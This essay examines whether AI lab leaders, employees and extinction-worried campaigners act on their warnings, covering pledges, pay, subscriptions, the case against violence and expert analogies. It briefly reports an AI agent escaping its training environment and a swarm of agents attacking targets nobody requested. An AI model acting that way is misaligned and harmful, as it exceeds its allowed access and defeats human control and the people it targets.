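Anthropic's best evidence that it acted on its warnings used to be a promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

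Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). According to Firstpost, the company also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

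These are different reasons. A company that cared only about safety wouldn't pause alone if doing so would make the world more dangerous. But the promise was meant to hold if pausing alone would only lose the company money and customers. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the commitment in 2023, so their existence can't be what changed. The company says it had hoped the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, and that this didn't happen. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

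Companies can also easily rewrite such promises. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July. Some of the changes may have been improvements, but a company that can revise its own limits every few weeks isn't tightly bound by them.

Some of the record is good. GovAI notes that policies of this type became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is evidence that a worried company can influence its rivals, and a company outside the industry probably couldn't have done so. In September 2026 Anthropic committed, without waiting for anyone else, to give independent evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Amodei says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models that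 September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. Both companies are describing their own sacrifices, so their claims should be discounted somewhat.

Musk's case is harder to defend. He asked other people to pause training larger models and then hired a team to train them. He could reply that nobody had agreed to the pause, so he might as well compete, but he would then have to provide evidence that xAI would be more careful than the companies it was trying to catch.

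### How much speed did they add?

The companies' record is worst on speeding up AI development. A commenter on Akash's forum post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* complains that the leaders of the race are all "AI Safety companies". The commenter says ChatGPT led people who would otherwise never have looked at the field to put billions of dollars into making AI more capable, and also mentions a professor at Peking University who had just urged China to go all-in to beat the United States.

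Amodei admits part of this. He says a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic has been well ahead. Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was outcompeting OpenAI and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

Speeding up AI early on brings forward every later stage, including the one that Amodei now wants to stretch out. It also gives legislators and the public fewer years to prepare. A defender could answer that the early speed did little harm because, as Amodei argues, researchers couldn't have used extra time in 2023. Safety researchers may have had little to learn from that year's models, but legislators could still have used the time to prepare.

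So the founders' defence depends on whether the extra caution has been worth the extra speed, which nobody has shown either way. A founder who sincerely believes it has been isn't a hypocrite, though he has an obvious interest in believing it.

### The share offering and the calls to slow down

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a protest titled *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors and employees while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit its own interests. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

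The signatories disagree about AI. Soares and Dan Hendrycks think the danger of extinction is very real, Gary Marcus doesn't, and Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, is a leading campaigner for faster progress. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, also counts Nobel and Turing prize winners among them. People with such different views can agree that Anthropic behaves badly, but their statement doesn't show whether Anthropic's leaders believe their own warnings, and the signatories don't claim that the leaders disbelieve them.

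Its best point is about self-improvement. Amodei wrote in September that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". In the same essay he said this was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, so he came close to warning against his own company's conduct. Investors weren't put off. The shares sold for $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and opened the next day at $111.50.

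By then the companies had started to ask for limits on themselves. Amodei's reasons, given in September, were that AI had been speeding up since the summer and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed putting evaluators inside every leading company, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and finally trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Altman and Musk welcomed the plan. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on self-improvement.

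In OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, Altman and Brockman call on labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin points out that they don't say where the first threshold should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

A company can sincerely ask for a limit on everyone without first imposing it on itself. A fishing company, for example, can ask for quotas and keep fishing until they come, because it can't save the stock alone. But it should be willing to accept a quota that reduces its own profits. Karpf observes that Amodei is asking to slow down a race that his own company is winning, just before selling its shares. A slower race might protect its lead, and Amodei himself says that coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".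 These calls therefore require little sacrifice. If a lab supported a specific limit that would delay its own next model, that would be much better evidence that it believes its warnings.

Amodei still calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence is compatible with this, since people can hope to find one in time. But the whole defence depends on Amodei's claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts this without arguing for it.

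### Employees who stay and employees who leave

Employees have less power than founders, and if they leave, the company hires the next person on its list. When a worried researcher leaves a safety team, their replacement may worry less, which is a decent reason for Hubinger to stay. This reason is weaker for someone in Coxon's old job, which was to make models more capable. A replacement would have done much the same work, so Coxon's staying would have added little danger but also prevented little. By leaving, he got a huge audience for his warning and probably more influence than he had ever had inside the company.

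Many employees want a limit that binds every company. In July 2026 staff published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI research once machines do most of it. It says each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The letter had 1,134 signatories, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and elsewhere, when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later reached 1,171. An ordinary engineer who signs and goes back to work is consistent, because one engineer can't set the pace of an industry. That excuse is weaker for signatories such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, who have a real say in how fast their companies go.

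Neel Nanda of DeepMind, who knows many safety researchers at the leading labs, says he would be shocked if half of them did not care strongly about reducing the risk of catastrophe. He says some of them speak up when they think their team has lost sight of that goal. He is vouching for friends, but he has also watched them work. He thinks it is more reasonable to doubt senior leaders, because their incentives are messier.

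Pay makes these cases harder to judge. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina's *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (2026). Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reports that the company's valuation had risen from $965 billion in May to about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Ignoring dilution, an employee whose shares were worth $2 million in May had about $3.1 million by November and could immediately sell about $310,000 worth.

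A pension is worth less to people who expect AI to kill everyone soon, but cash this year is worth as much to them as to anyone else. High pay therefore gives them a reason to stay, even if their warnings are sincere. It can also bias their beliefs, because a researcher who would lose millions by concluding that the work is indefensible will probably look harder for arguments that it isn't. Still, the money doesn't keep everyone from leaving. Coxon and Kokotajlo both left even though doing so put their shares at risk.

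### Accepting the risk for a longer life

Some people have a more selfish reason to want AI soon. If superintelligence could cure ageing, a person might accept a chance of dying early in exchange for a chance of living for centuries. Few say so in public, but Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research group Epoch AI, has written that he selfishly wants development to be fast enough to benefit his parents, his friends and himself, and that he will accept "a certain but not unbounded amount of risk" for it. He puts the chance that AI turns out bad for humanity overall at 15%, though he isn't very worried about a violent takeover.

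The argument depends on age. Let p be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if companies build it now, and q the lower chance if they take ten more years over it. Let m be the chance that a person dies of something else while waiting. Someone who cares only about living to see the cure should prefer speed if

1 − p > (1 − m)(1 − q)

Suppose the delay would cut the danger from 25% to 5%.

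| Man's age now | Chance of dying of something else within ten years | Chance of living to see the cure without the delay | Chance with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 3% | 75% | 92% |
| 54 | 10% | 75% | 86% |
| 77 | 50% | 75% | 48% |

The man of 77 should want AI as soon as possible, and the other two should want to wait. The answer changes at around age 65. So a selfish researcher in his twenties or thirties, in good health, has a reason to hurry only if he thinks delay would hardly make AI safer. If ten years of extra care cut the danger only from 25% to 23%, even the man of 35 would do very slightly better without the delay. Sick people and people with elderly parents have stronger reasons to want AI soon.

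The same reasoning applies to Amodei's wish to cure other people's diseases. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Even if AI could end all death the moment it arrived, waiting a year would be worth it, counting only people now alive, if that lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Amodei believes an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk", so by his own estimate he is right to want more time, and it is hard to justify rushing for the sake of the sick.

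Someone who accepts the gamble for selfish reasons can be sincere about the danger. The moral problem is that he is also gambling with the lives of people who never agreed to it.

### Paying for AI

A $20-a-month chatbot subscription costs $240 a year. It would take 339 million such subscriptions to bring in as much in a year as Anthropic raised in its share offering alone. One customer's spending is tiny by comparison, but it may still make a difference.

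A doomer can't dismiss the matter so quickly, because so many lives are at stake. Suppose that AI companies take in $2 trillion from customers over the next ten years, and that this money is entirely responsible for a 10% chance of extinction. One customer who spends $2,400 on subscriptions over that time contributes about a billionth of the total. A billionth of a 10% chance of killing 8 billion people is roughly one expected death. That estimate is far too high, since investors would pay for much of the research anyway. But if customers' money were responsible for only a tenth of the danger, the subscriptions would still cause a tenth of a death on average, which is a serious harm to weigh against help with emails.

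The same kind of calculation can justify the subscription. Suppose $10 billion spent on AI safety over the decade would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Then $2,400 would save about 19 lives on average. On these invented figures, a doomer who uses a chatbot to do slightly more safety work, or who gives a few hundred dollars to AI safety, does far more good than the subscription does harm. People who think it is wrong to fund a dangerous project at all won't accept this argument. Torres quotes Noam Chomsky's advice that the way to reduce terrorism is to "stop participating in it".

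Companies that build AI into their own products can spend far more on it than individuals do. One that pays a lab $1 million a month spends as much as 50,000 subscribers, and it can make its own customers depend on the technology. A doomer who runs such a business needs a better justification than someone who asks a chatbot for recipes. But a customer that large can also bargain with the lab by asking about safeguards and threatening to go elsewhere.

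Boycotts have the same problem of scale. If a million subscribers cancelled, the companies would lose $240 million a year, about 0.3% of what Anthropic raised in its offering. A boycott would do more through publicity. Amodei says companies respond when recruits explain why they turned down a job, and that something similar sometimes happens with customers. If he is right, people who leave would do more good by telling the company what would bring them back. Cancelling silently might do harm, since the people most likely to cancel care about safety, and the company would be left with customers who don't.

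Switching companies is difficult for the same reasons as founding one. A customer who leaves Anthropic over its abandoned pledge may end up paying a rival that never made one. People who want every company to stop have a simpler choice, because they can refuse to pay any of them.

Campaigners who use AI are clearly hypocrites only if they tell everyone else to stop using it. Most of those who use it to write leaflets or check legislation want to stop companies from building more powerful systems, and don't condemn the use of existing chatbots. Paying for a chatbot is more awkward, because the money helps to fund the next model. A free account avoids most of that problem, though it still adds to the number of users a company can show investors. Using AI can also help campaigners understand what the systems can do.

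### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

All this assumes that people in the industry mean what they say. Many critics think the warnings are really advertising. Serazio (2026) makes a careful version of this argument in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. He argues that because AI is extremely expensive and its business model is still speculative, companies have to persuade investors and the public that it is extraordinarily powerful. A technology that could wipe out civilization, he writes, "can surely handle some work emails". Serazio grants that the risks may be real. He thinks a warning can be both alarm and advertising, and that Coxon's and Amodei's warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not".

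Alexander lists two less generous versions. Companies might talk about extinction to distract people from harms happening now, or to persuade governments that only a few large firms can be trusted with AI, which would shut out smaller competitors.

Serazio's own research counts against the idea that companies rely on fear to sell AI. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. Amodei was also upbeat in the video for prospective Anthropic shareholders, where he spoke of "an age of miracles", although he said the company must manage the risks carefully.

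The people with the most to sell don't usually talk about doom. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has said he never worried about the technology. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2018 Jeff Bezos of Amazon called them overhyped. If talk of extinction were good for business, they would probably do more of it.

Serazio could reply that companies don't need to advertise their warnings, because newspapers report warnings for free. Nobody knows how much of Anthropic's share price came from hopes that its technology was powerful enough to be dangerous, but the September warnings didn't prevent a record offering two months later.

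Alexander's first argument against the critics is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites the survey described above, in which 72% of the researchers also wanted AI safety research to get more priority. Bengio and many others warn of catastrophe without a product to sell. Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. The belief didn't start as a marketing campaign and doesn't depend on one, though companies could still exploit outsiders' sincere worry.

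His other main argument is that the leaders said the same things before they had companies. This is convincing for Amodei, who had nothing to sell in 2013. On a podcast in 2017, when he worked at OpenAI, he said he feared an arms race and hoped that companies could cooperate. He hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money?" Amodei's plan of September 2026 looks a lot like Hedley's, so Amodei can't have invented it for the share offering. The argument is weaker for Altman, whose blog post came less than a year before he started OpenAI and whose public warnings have since faded and returned.

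Alexander and Torres cite much the same old warnings, Alexander to show that the founders aren't lying and Torres to show that they knew their work was dangerous. Both can be right. The longer Amodei has believed in the danger, the less likely it is that he made it up, but the more he has to explain why he is building AI.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball argues that the technology companies promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond everyone else's understanding, and did it so well that they now seem to believe it themselves. His theory doesn't require anyone to lie, though he gives little evidence about what people at these companies believe. But people do tend to believe things that make their work important, and Alexander's reply doesn't rule that out. A founder who thinks AI might kill everyone, and that he is unusually careful, has a sincere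 reason to want more money and more influence over the rules, so he could do almost everything that a cynic would do in his place.

The companies' conduct on regulation is easier to check than their motives. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on the most powerful models, and Anthropic asked for changes that weakened it. This counts against the theory that the companies warn of doom to get strict rules that only they can afford. Their conduct also fits poorly with their earlier warnings about how dangerous those models might become.

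## Why do people who expect extinction not turn to violence?

Critics who ask why worried researchers don't resign sometimes also ask why they don't attack the companies. *You can't trust violence*, a LessWrong post that opposes violence, gives the usual form of the taunt: "If you really thought AI could kill everyone, you'd be bombing AI companies". This is the same consistency argument as asking why they haven't cashed in their pensions, applied to a far more extreme act.

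A more careful version of this argument uses expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. About 8 billion people are alive, so an act that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. By that arithmetic, almost anything that might slow AI down seems permissible, and critics infer that people who rule out violence don't believe in the danger.

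The Dossier's *AI doomers built a radical ideology* directs this argument at utilitarians, who judge acts by their total consequences and are common in AI safety. It accepts that they prefer petitions and lobbying, but asks at what point sticking to democratic methods becomes "a moral abdication" if those efforts fail and the companies carry on. It commends prominent doomers for condemning violence, but says none of them has answered this question.

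### Would violence prevent extinction?

Yudkowsky answers this question at length in his April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. His main answer is that violence wouldn't work, because no single person or company is essential to AI. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed. If one researcher missed a discovery, another would make it a few months later.

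In many campaigns, partial success is worthwhile. Closing one coal plant, for example, means slightly less warming. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence is different because stopping 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of humanity.

There is good reason to think that harming one participant in AI development would achieve nothing, because others would build AI anyway. The same argument is a poor excuse for running an AI company.

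Yudkowsky's reply is incomplete, because a delay could be valuable to a doomer who thinks researchers would use the time well. One reader of the essay suggested that an attacker might also hope to frighten executives into slowing down. There is little sign that attacks have this effect. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that after an attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, executives reconsidered their personal security and how they talk about their products. But according to Amodei, AI development sped up that summer.

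Violence would also damage the campaign for a treaty. In *Terrorism is bad actually*, nablatheta explains that societies punish the cause as well as the attacker because, if violence worked, everyone with a grievance would use it. Sympathizers therefore turn away, and the victims become martyrs.

The historical evidence also favors nonviolence, though less firmly. Yudkowsky cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements reach their goals more often, especially in countries with working police. A commenter who had reviewed research on protests was 90% confident that peaceful ones work and 80% confident that violent ones don't, but only 40% confident that violent ones backfire. Others objected that successful movements hide their violence afterwards, and that revolutions have sometimes succeeded. But a revolution has to replace one government, whereas an attacker trying to prevent superintelligence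 would have to stop research in every country.

The expected-value argument for violence fails because an attack could backfire, and high stakes multiply the harm from a mistake as well as the benefit from a success. Suppose an attack had a 1% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, and a 10% chance of discrediting the people who want a treaty and so raising the risk by the same amount. On average, it would raise the risk by 0.009 percentage points, the equivalent of 720,000 deaths. These figures are invented, but they show that a higher p(doom) doesn't make violence more reasonable if violence is more likely to hurt than help.

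Yudkowsky compares people who expect extinction to a parent whose child may have cancer. However sure the parent is of the diagnosis, "killing puppies doesn't cure cancer". A reader objected that puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas Altman does influence AI. That is fair, but attacking Altman wouldn't stop the work if other people would do it instead.

### Would it be wrong even if it worked?

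A critic can reply that Yudkowsky has only called violence useless, not immoral. Yudkowsky chooses this argument on purpose, writing that some people wouldn't be convinced by hearing that his allies are good people with morals, whereas the argument that violence wouldn't work "answers for all". But that argument might not restrain someone who disagrees with him about how the AI industry works, so the moral objection matters too.

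Most moral views forbid injuring or killing people because of a disputed forecast. Self-defence, the usual justification for force, requires that the threat be immediate, that there be no peaceful alternative, and that the force be proportionate and able to stop the threat. The expected-value argument addresses only proportionality. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% also thinks there is at least a 90% chance that the executive they might attack will not cause it. Peaceful alternatives also exist, and campaigners have had some success with them, such as the AI safety laws in California and New York.

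Refusing violence on moral grounds doesn't show that someone doubts the danger. A surgeon can refuse to kill one patient for organs that would save five others while still expecting the five to die.

Strict utilitarians can't appeal to a limit of that kind, but they have good reason to adopt a firm rule against violence, because people who conclude that their case is an exception are often wrong. Suppose 1,000 people who fear extinction each consider an attack that would do harm, and each has a 99.9% chance of recognizing that it would. The chance that at least one gets it wrong is 63%. This is a version of what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, in which anyone in a group can act alone and the person who does is likely to be the one who has misjudged most badly. A rule helps only if people follow it even when they feel sure they have found an exception.

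### Why Yudkowsky wants states to use force

Yudkowsky does call for force, and critics often quote him on it. In a 2023 article for *TIME*, he wrote that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* describes his proposed treaty, which would put the specialized chips needed for large AI systems in a limited number of data centres under international supervision and forbid anyone to push AI further towards superintelligence. States would enforce it with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed.

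Yudkowsky accepts that states would have to use force to uphold a ban, but he distinguishes force that people can predict and avoid from force that they can't. Someone who pays their taxes knows that the police won't come for them, and the rules come from a short list of authorities. Private attackers aren't limited to any such list, so nobody can be sure of staying safe from them. Yudkowsky also thinks only states could make a ban work everywhere. If Iceland alone allowed the research, a superintelligence built there could still kill people on the other side of the world.

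The distinction is less clear between countries. A critic in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the article, *Pausing AI developments isn't enough. We need to shut it all*, pointed out that the proposal covers countries that never signed the treaty, so an airstrike on one of them wouldn't simply be treaty enforcement. Yudkowsky's own example is a secret data centre in North Korea, which could avoid the strike by obeying a clear warning but would not have agreed to the rule. He also accepts the proposal's risk of war because he thinks the alternative is extinction.

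He compares the treaty to the control of nuclear weapons. People who feared nuclear war in 1945 didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to show that they meant it. They built a coalition and then an international system that slowed the spread of the weapons. The comparison explains well why frightened people might choose diplomacy, but it gives less reason to expect a ban to hold, since nine countries now have nuclear weapons and Yudkowsky thinks even one superintelligence would be too many. Still, a doomer can fully believe in the danger and support a treaty that may fail.

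### Attacks and threats in 2025 and 2026

A few people have allegedly turned to violence or threatened it. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the co-founder had allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025. He was still missing in April 2026.

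Someone tried to firebomb Altman's home on 10 April 2026, but nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. He was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction", according to court papers described in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty to charges that include attempted murder. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis (*Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). Police have looked into whether he had help (*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, Maxwell, 2026).

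Other incidents have a weaker connection with fear of extinction, or none. Someone fired shots at Altman's home two days later, but Fortune (2026) reports that the authorities tied only the first attack to hatred of AI. Days earlier, someone had shot at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who supported a data centre. Local opposition to data centres is mostly about electricity bills and noise. Ellis and colleagues found that San Francisco police have also responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. GNET (2026), a research network that studies extremism online, says that AI researchers as well as executives have faced threats.

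Safety and protest groups immediately condemned the April attack. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called it "utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). The suspect had joined the public Discord server of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI, about two years before the attack. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he posted 34 messages, none of them an explicit call to violence, and that moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He held no role in the group and attended no events. Stop AI said that he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would.

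### Do the warnings still inspire violence?

Many critics accept that the leading doomers oppose violence but blame them for it anyway. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, told doomers to look hard at "what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalize young, anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence.

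It is reasonable to worry that expecting extinction could lead people to violence. Tech Policy Press' *Less apocalyptic rhetoric can help mitigate anti-tech violence* argues that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk and are more willing to support extreme acts. But it also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. Almost all of those more than 100 million people are peaceful, so the belief by itself very rarely leads to violence. Rare cases still matter when a warning reaches an audience as large as Coxon's.

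Some people in AI safety partly agree. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it would be wrong to blame the safety community. But he said people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for a justification of extreme action, and that preventing this takes constant effort.

Yudkowsky thinks leaders should clearly ask the public to stay peaceful, but can't be expected to persuade every mentally ill person who hears them. He argues that if the danger is real, staying silent about it could lead to everyone's death. PauseAI adds that without peaceful movements, frightened people would be alone, with nobody urging restraint. Platformer, in *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, similarly expects less violence from people who believe that votes and laws can control AI companies, and criticizes OpenAI for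 fighting such laws. The companies also spread the fear themselves. Combs (2026) reports in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate.

The possibility that a warning will lead to violence is a reason to give it carefully, stating its uncertainty and offering listeners something lawful to do, but it isn't evidence that the warning is false. The taunt about bombing is harder to defend, because it implies to frightened people that believers prove their sincerity through violence. The suspect in the April attack allegedly wrote that he had to lead by example and "show that I am fully sincere in my message".

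### What peaceful conduct says about belief

If someone thinks an attack would fail, set back their cause and be wrong in any case, they won't carry one out, however likely they think extinction is. Someone who is only pretending to be afraid won't either, so restraint is little evidence of whether a person's fear is sincere. Suppose one sincere doomer in 100,000 turns to violence and no pretender ever does. A critic who is 50% confident that a doomer is sincere should lower that figure by less than a thousandth of a percentage point after learning that the doomer is peaceful.

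The taunt that doomers would turn to violence if they believed their own warnings applies only to someone who says both that an attack would reduce the danger and that any act that reduces it is justified. Yudkowsky, the doomer whom critics most often accuse of inciting violence, denies that an attack would reduce the danger.

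## Do experts in other high-stakes fields live by their own warnings?

Experts in other fields also warn about dangers and then ignore their own advice. Climate scientists fly to conferences, and some doctors smoke. Few people conclude that the scientists doubt global warming or that the doctors think cigarettes are safe. But when doomers don't live by what they say, critics find it strange and explain it as insincerity.

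Experts in other high-stakes fields are a useful comparison because hardly anyone doubts that they believe their own warnings. If people who certainly believe a warning often fail to act on it, inaction can't be a reliable sign of disbelief. Researchers have measured how often experts in several fields fail to follow their own warnings.

### Climate researchers who fly

For *Use of aviation by climate change researchers* (2020), Whitmarsh, Capstick and colleagues surveyed 1,408 people. In August 2017 they emailed about 10,000 academics at thirty universities drawn from the top, middle and bottom thirds of a world ranking, and they also recruited through a network of environmental scientists. They compared the 219 respondents for whom climate change or sustainability was a major part of their work with about 830 academics who didn't work on these subjects at all.

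The specialists flew more for work, taking two to three flights a year while the others took two, according to CAST, the research centre that ran the survey. These are corrected figures, as an earlier version of the paper gave higher numbers for both groups. Fieldwork explains part of the difference, since 65% of the specialists did some, compared with 41% of the others. But the specialists still travelled abroad more after the researchers allowed for fieldwork.

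Among academics in general, those who worried more about climate change didn't fly any less. Whitmarsh and her co-authors estimated how strongly each of about twenty factors was related to flying, holding the others constant. The estimate was 0.42 for being a professor and 0.36 for flying a lot for leisure, but −0.02 for worry about climate change, which is indistinguishable from zero. A critic who used travel records to guess which academics feared global warming would do no better than chance.

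The specialists' beliefs did affect some of their decisions, though.

| What respondents said they did | Climate specialists | Other academics |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a work event in the past year because of the trip's carbon footprint | 29% | 5% |
| Travelled for work by train or other means for the same reason | 38% | 17% |
| Bought carbon offsets for work flights at least occasionally | 44% | 26% |

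Someone who gets ten invitations and turns down two will still fly more than a colleague who gets three and accepts them all. The number of flights mostly reflects a person's job, and the effect of their beliefs shows up only in the trips they turn down. Asking whether a doomer has a pension may miss the effect of their beliefs in the same way.

These figures give a real example of the pattern that the earlier discussion of pensions illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a stranger is equally likely to be a climate specialist or one of the other academics. Learning that the stranger has skipped a trip because of its carbon footprint raises the chance that they are a specialist from 50% to 85%, while learning that they haven't lowers it only to 43%. The parallel is loose, because most of the other academics presumably believe in climate change too.

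Only 14% of the people contacted for the survey replied, and nobody checked their answers. Climate specialists know which answers look good, so the true share who skipped a trip may be lower than 29%. They also had more trips to skip. The data come from before the pandemic, when video meetings were much less common.

In the University of Bath's *Climate scientists fly more than other researchers first global study suggests*, Whitmarsh says that climate scientists, like many professionals, struggle to square their environmental commitments with "competing professional and personal demands". She does not attribute their flying to disbelief. They gave the same reasons for flying as other researchers, such as convenience and keeping up contacts. A scientist who stays home misses the conference, which goes ahead anyway. Many AI lab employees describe their position in similar terms when they ask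 for a slowdown that binds every company.

### Doctors as patients

Medicine is a more personal test, because doctors who ignore medical advice put their own health at risk. *Is Great Information Good Enough?* (Frakes, Gruber and Jena, 2019) used ten years of US military health records, including the care that nearly 35,000 military doctors received as patients. It compared the doctors with other officers treated at the same base in the same year, and the doctors' families with the other officers' families. Cost was not a factor, since active-duty members and their families generally got free care.

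The economists chose treatments on which medical opinion is fairly settled. Some are wasteful, such as a chest X-ray before a cataract operation. Others are clearly worthwhile, including regular tests for people with diabetes, statins for people with heart disease, and childhood vaccines.

Doctors did only slightly better than other officers. They usually received less of the wasteful care, but the difference was generally less than a fifth of the gap between the other officers' care and the guidelines. For example, if 30% of other officers had a test that nobody needed, more than 24% of doctors would have had it. The difference was clearest in births, where doctors without complications such as twins or a previous caesarean were 2.9 percentage points less likely than other women to have a caesarean, a reduction of about 15%. On worthwhile care, doctors did about as well as other officers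 or slightly better.

This is good evidence that knowledge often makes little difference to what people do, but it doesn't show that doctors ignore their own warnings. A psychiatrist who has a needless X-ray before a hernia operation has probably never warned anybody against one. Patients also don't decide on their treatment alone. According to The Hospitalist, the economists suggest that even very well-informed patients defer to the doctor treating them.

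A larger Swedish study, *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022), found that doctors and their close relatives followed guidelines on medicines slightly less often than other patients did. Across 63 guidelines, their rate was 3.8 percentage points below the 54.4% for similar patients with no doctor in the family. Some of them may have had good reasons, since a guideline is written for a typical patient and a doctor may be able to tell when it doesn't suit a particular one. Doomers may likewise have reasons an outsider doesn't see for keeping a pension, such as expecting survivors to need capital.

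Experts do act on what they know when doing so is easy. In a study of headache medicine purchases described by Frakes and colleagues, pharmacists chose the generic about 91% of the time, compared with 74% for the average shopper. The generic is cheaper and works just as well, and pharmacists need nobody's permission to buy it.

Failing to do something easy is stronger evidence of disbelief than failing to do something hard, so the pharmacists' choices suggest a better test than the ones critics of doomers normally use. A pharmacist who always paid extra for brand-name drugs would raise more doubts than a climate scientist who flew to a conference. Resigning from an AI lab is a large sacrifice, so staying is weak evidence about what an employee believes. It would be much harder to explain an employee who put the chance of extinction at 50% but had never mentioned it to their family, supported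 any safety measure or given a dollar to prevent it. Doing these things wouldn't prove that someone was worried, though, because people who were only pretending could easily do them too.

### Ethics professors

Doomers who call it wrong to build superintelligence are making a moral claim as well as a forecast. Ethics professors, who spend their careers on how people should behave, are a closer comparison for them. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors of other subjects about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, eating meat and keeping in touch with one's mother. They also measured some of these behaviours directly. The ethicists didn't behave clearly better than the other two groups on any of the eight matters.

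The results on meat are the most striking. Of the ethicists, 60% rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of the professors outside philosophy, a difference of 41 percentage points. But the groups differed by only 8 points in what they reported eating, with 37% of the ethicists and 45% of the professors outside philosophy saying they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal.

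These totals show that a large difference in moral opinion can go with a small difference in conduct, even among people who think about morality for a living. They don't prove that any ethicist ate what they condemned, because the 37% could all be among the 40% who saw nothing wrong with it.

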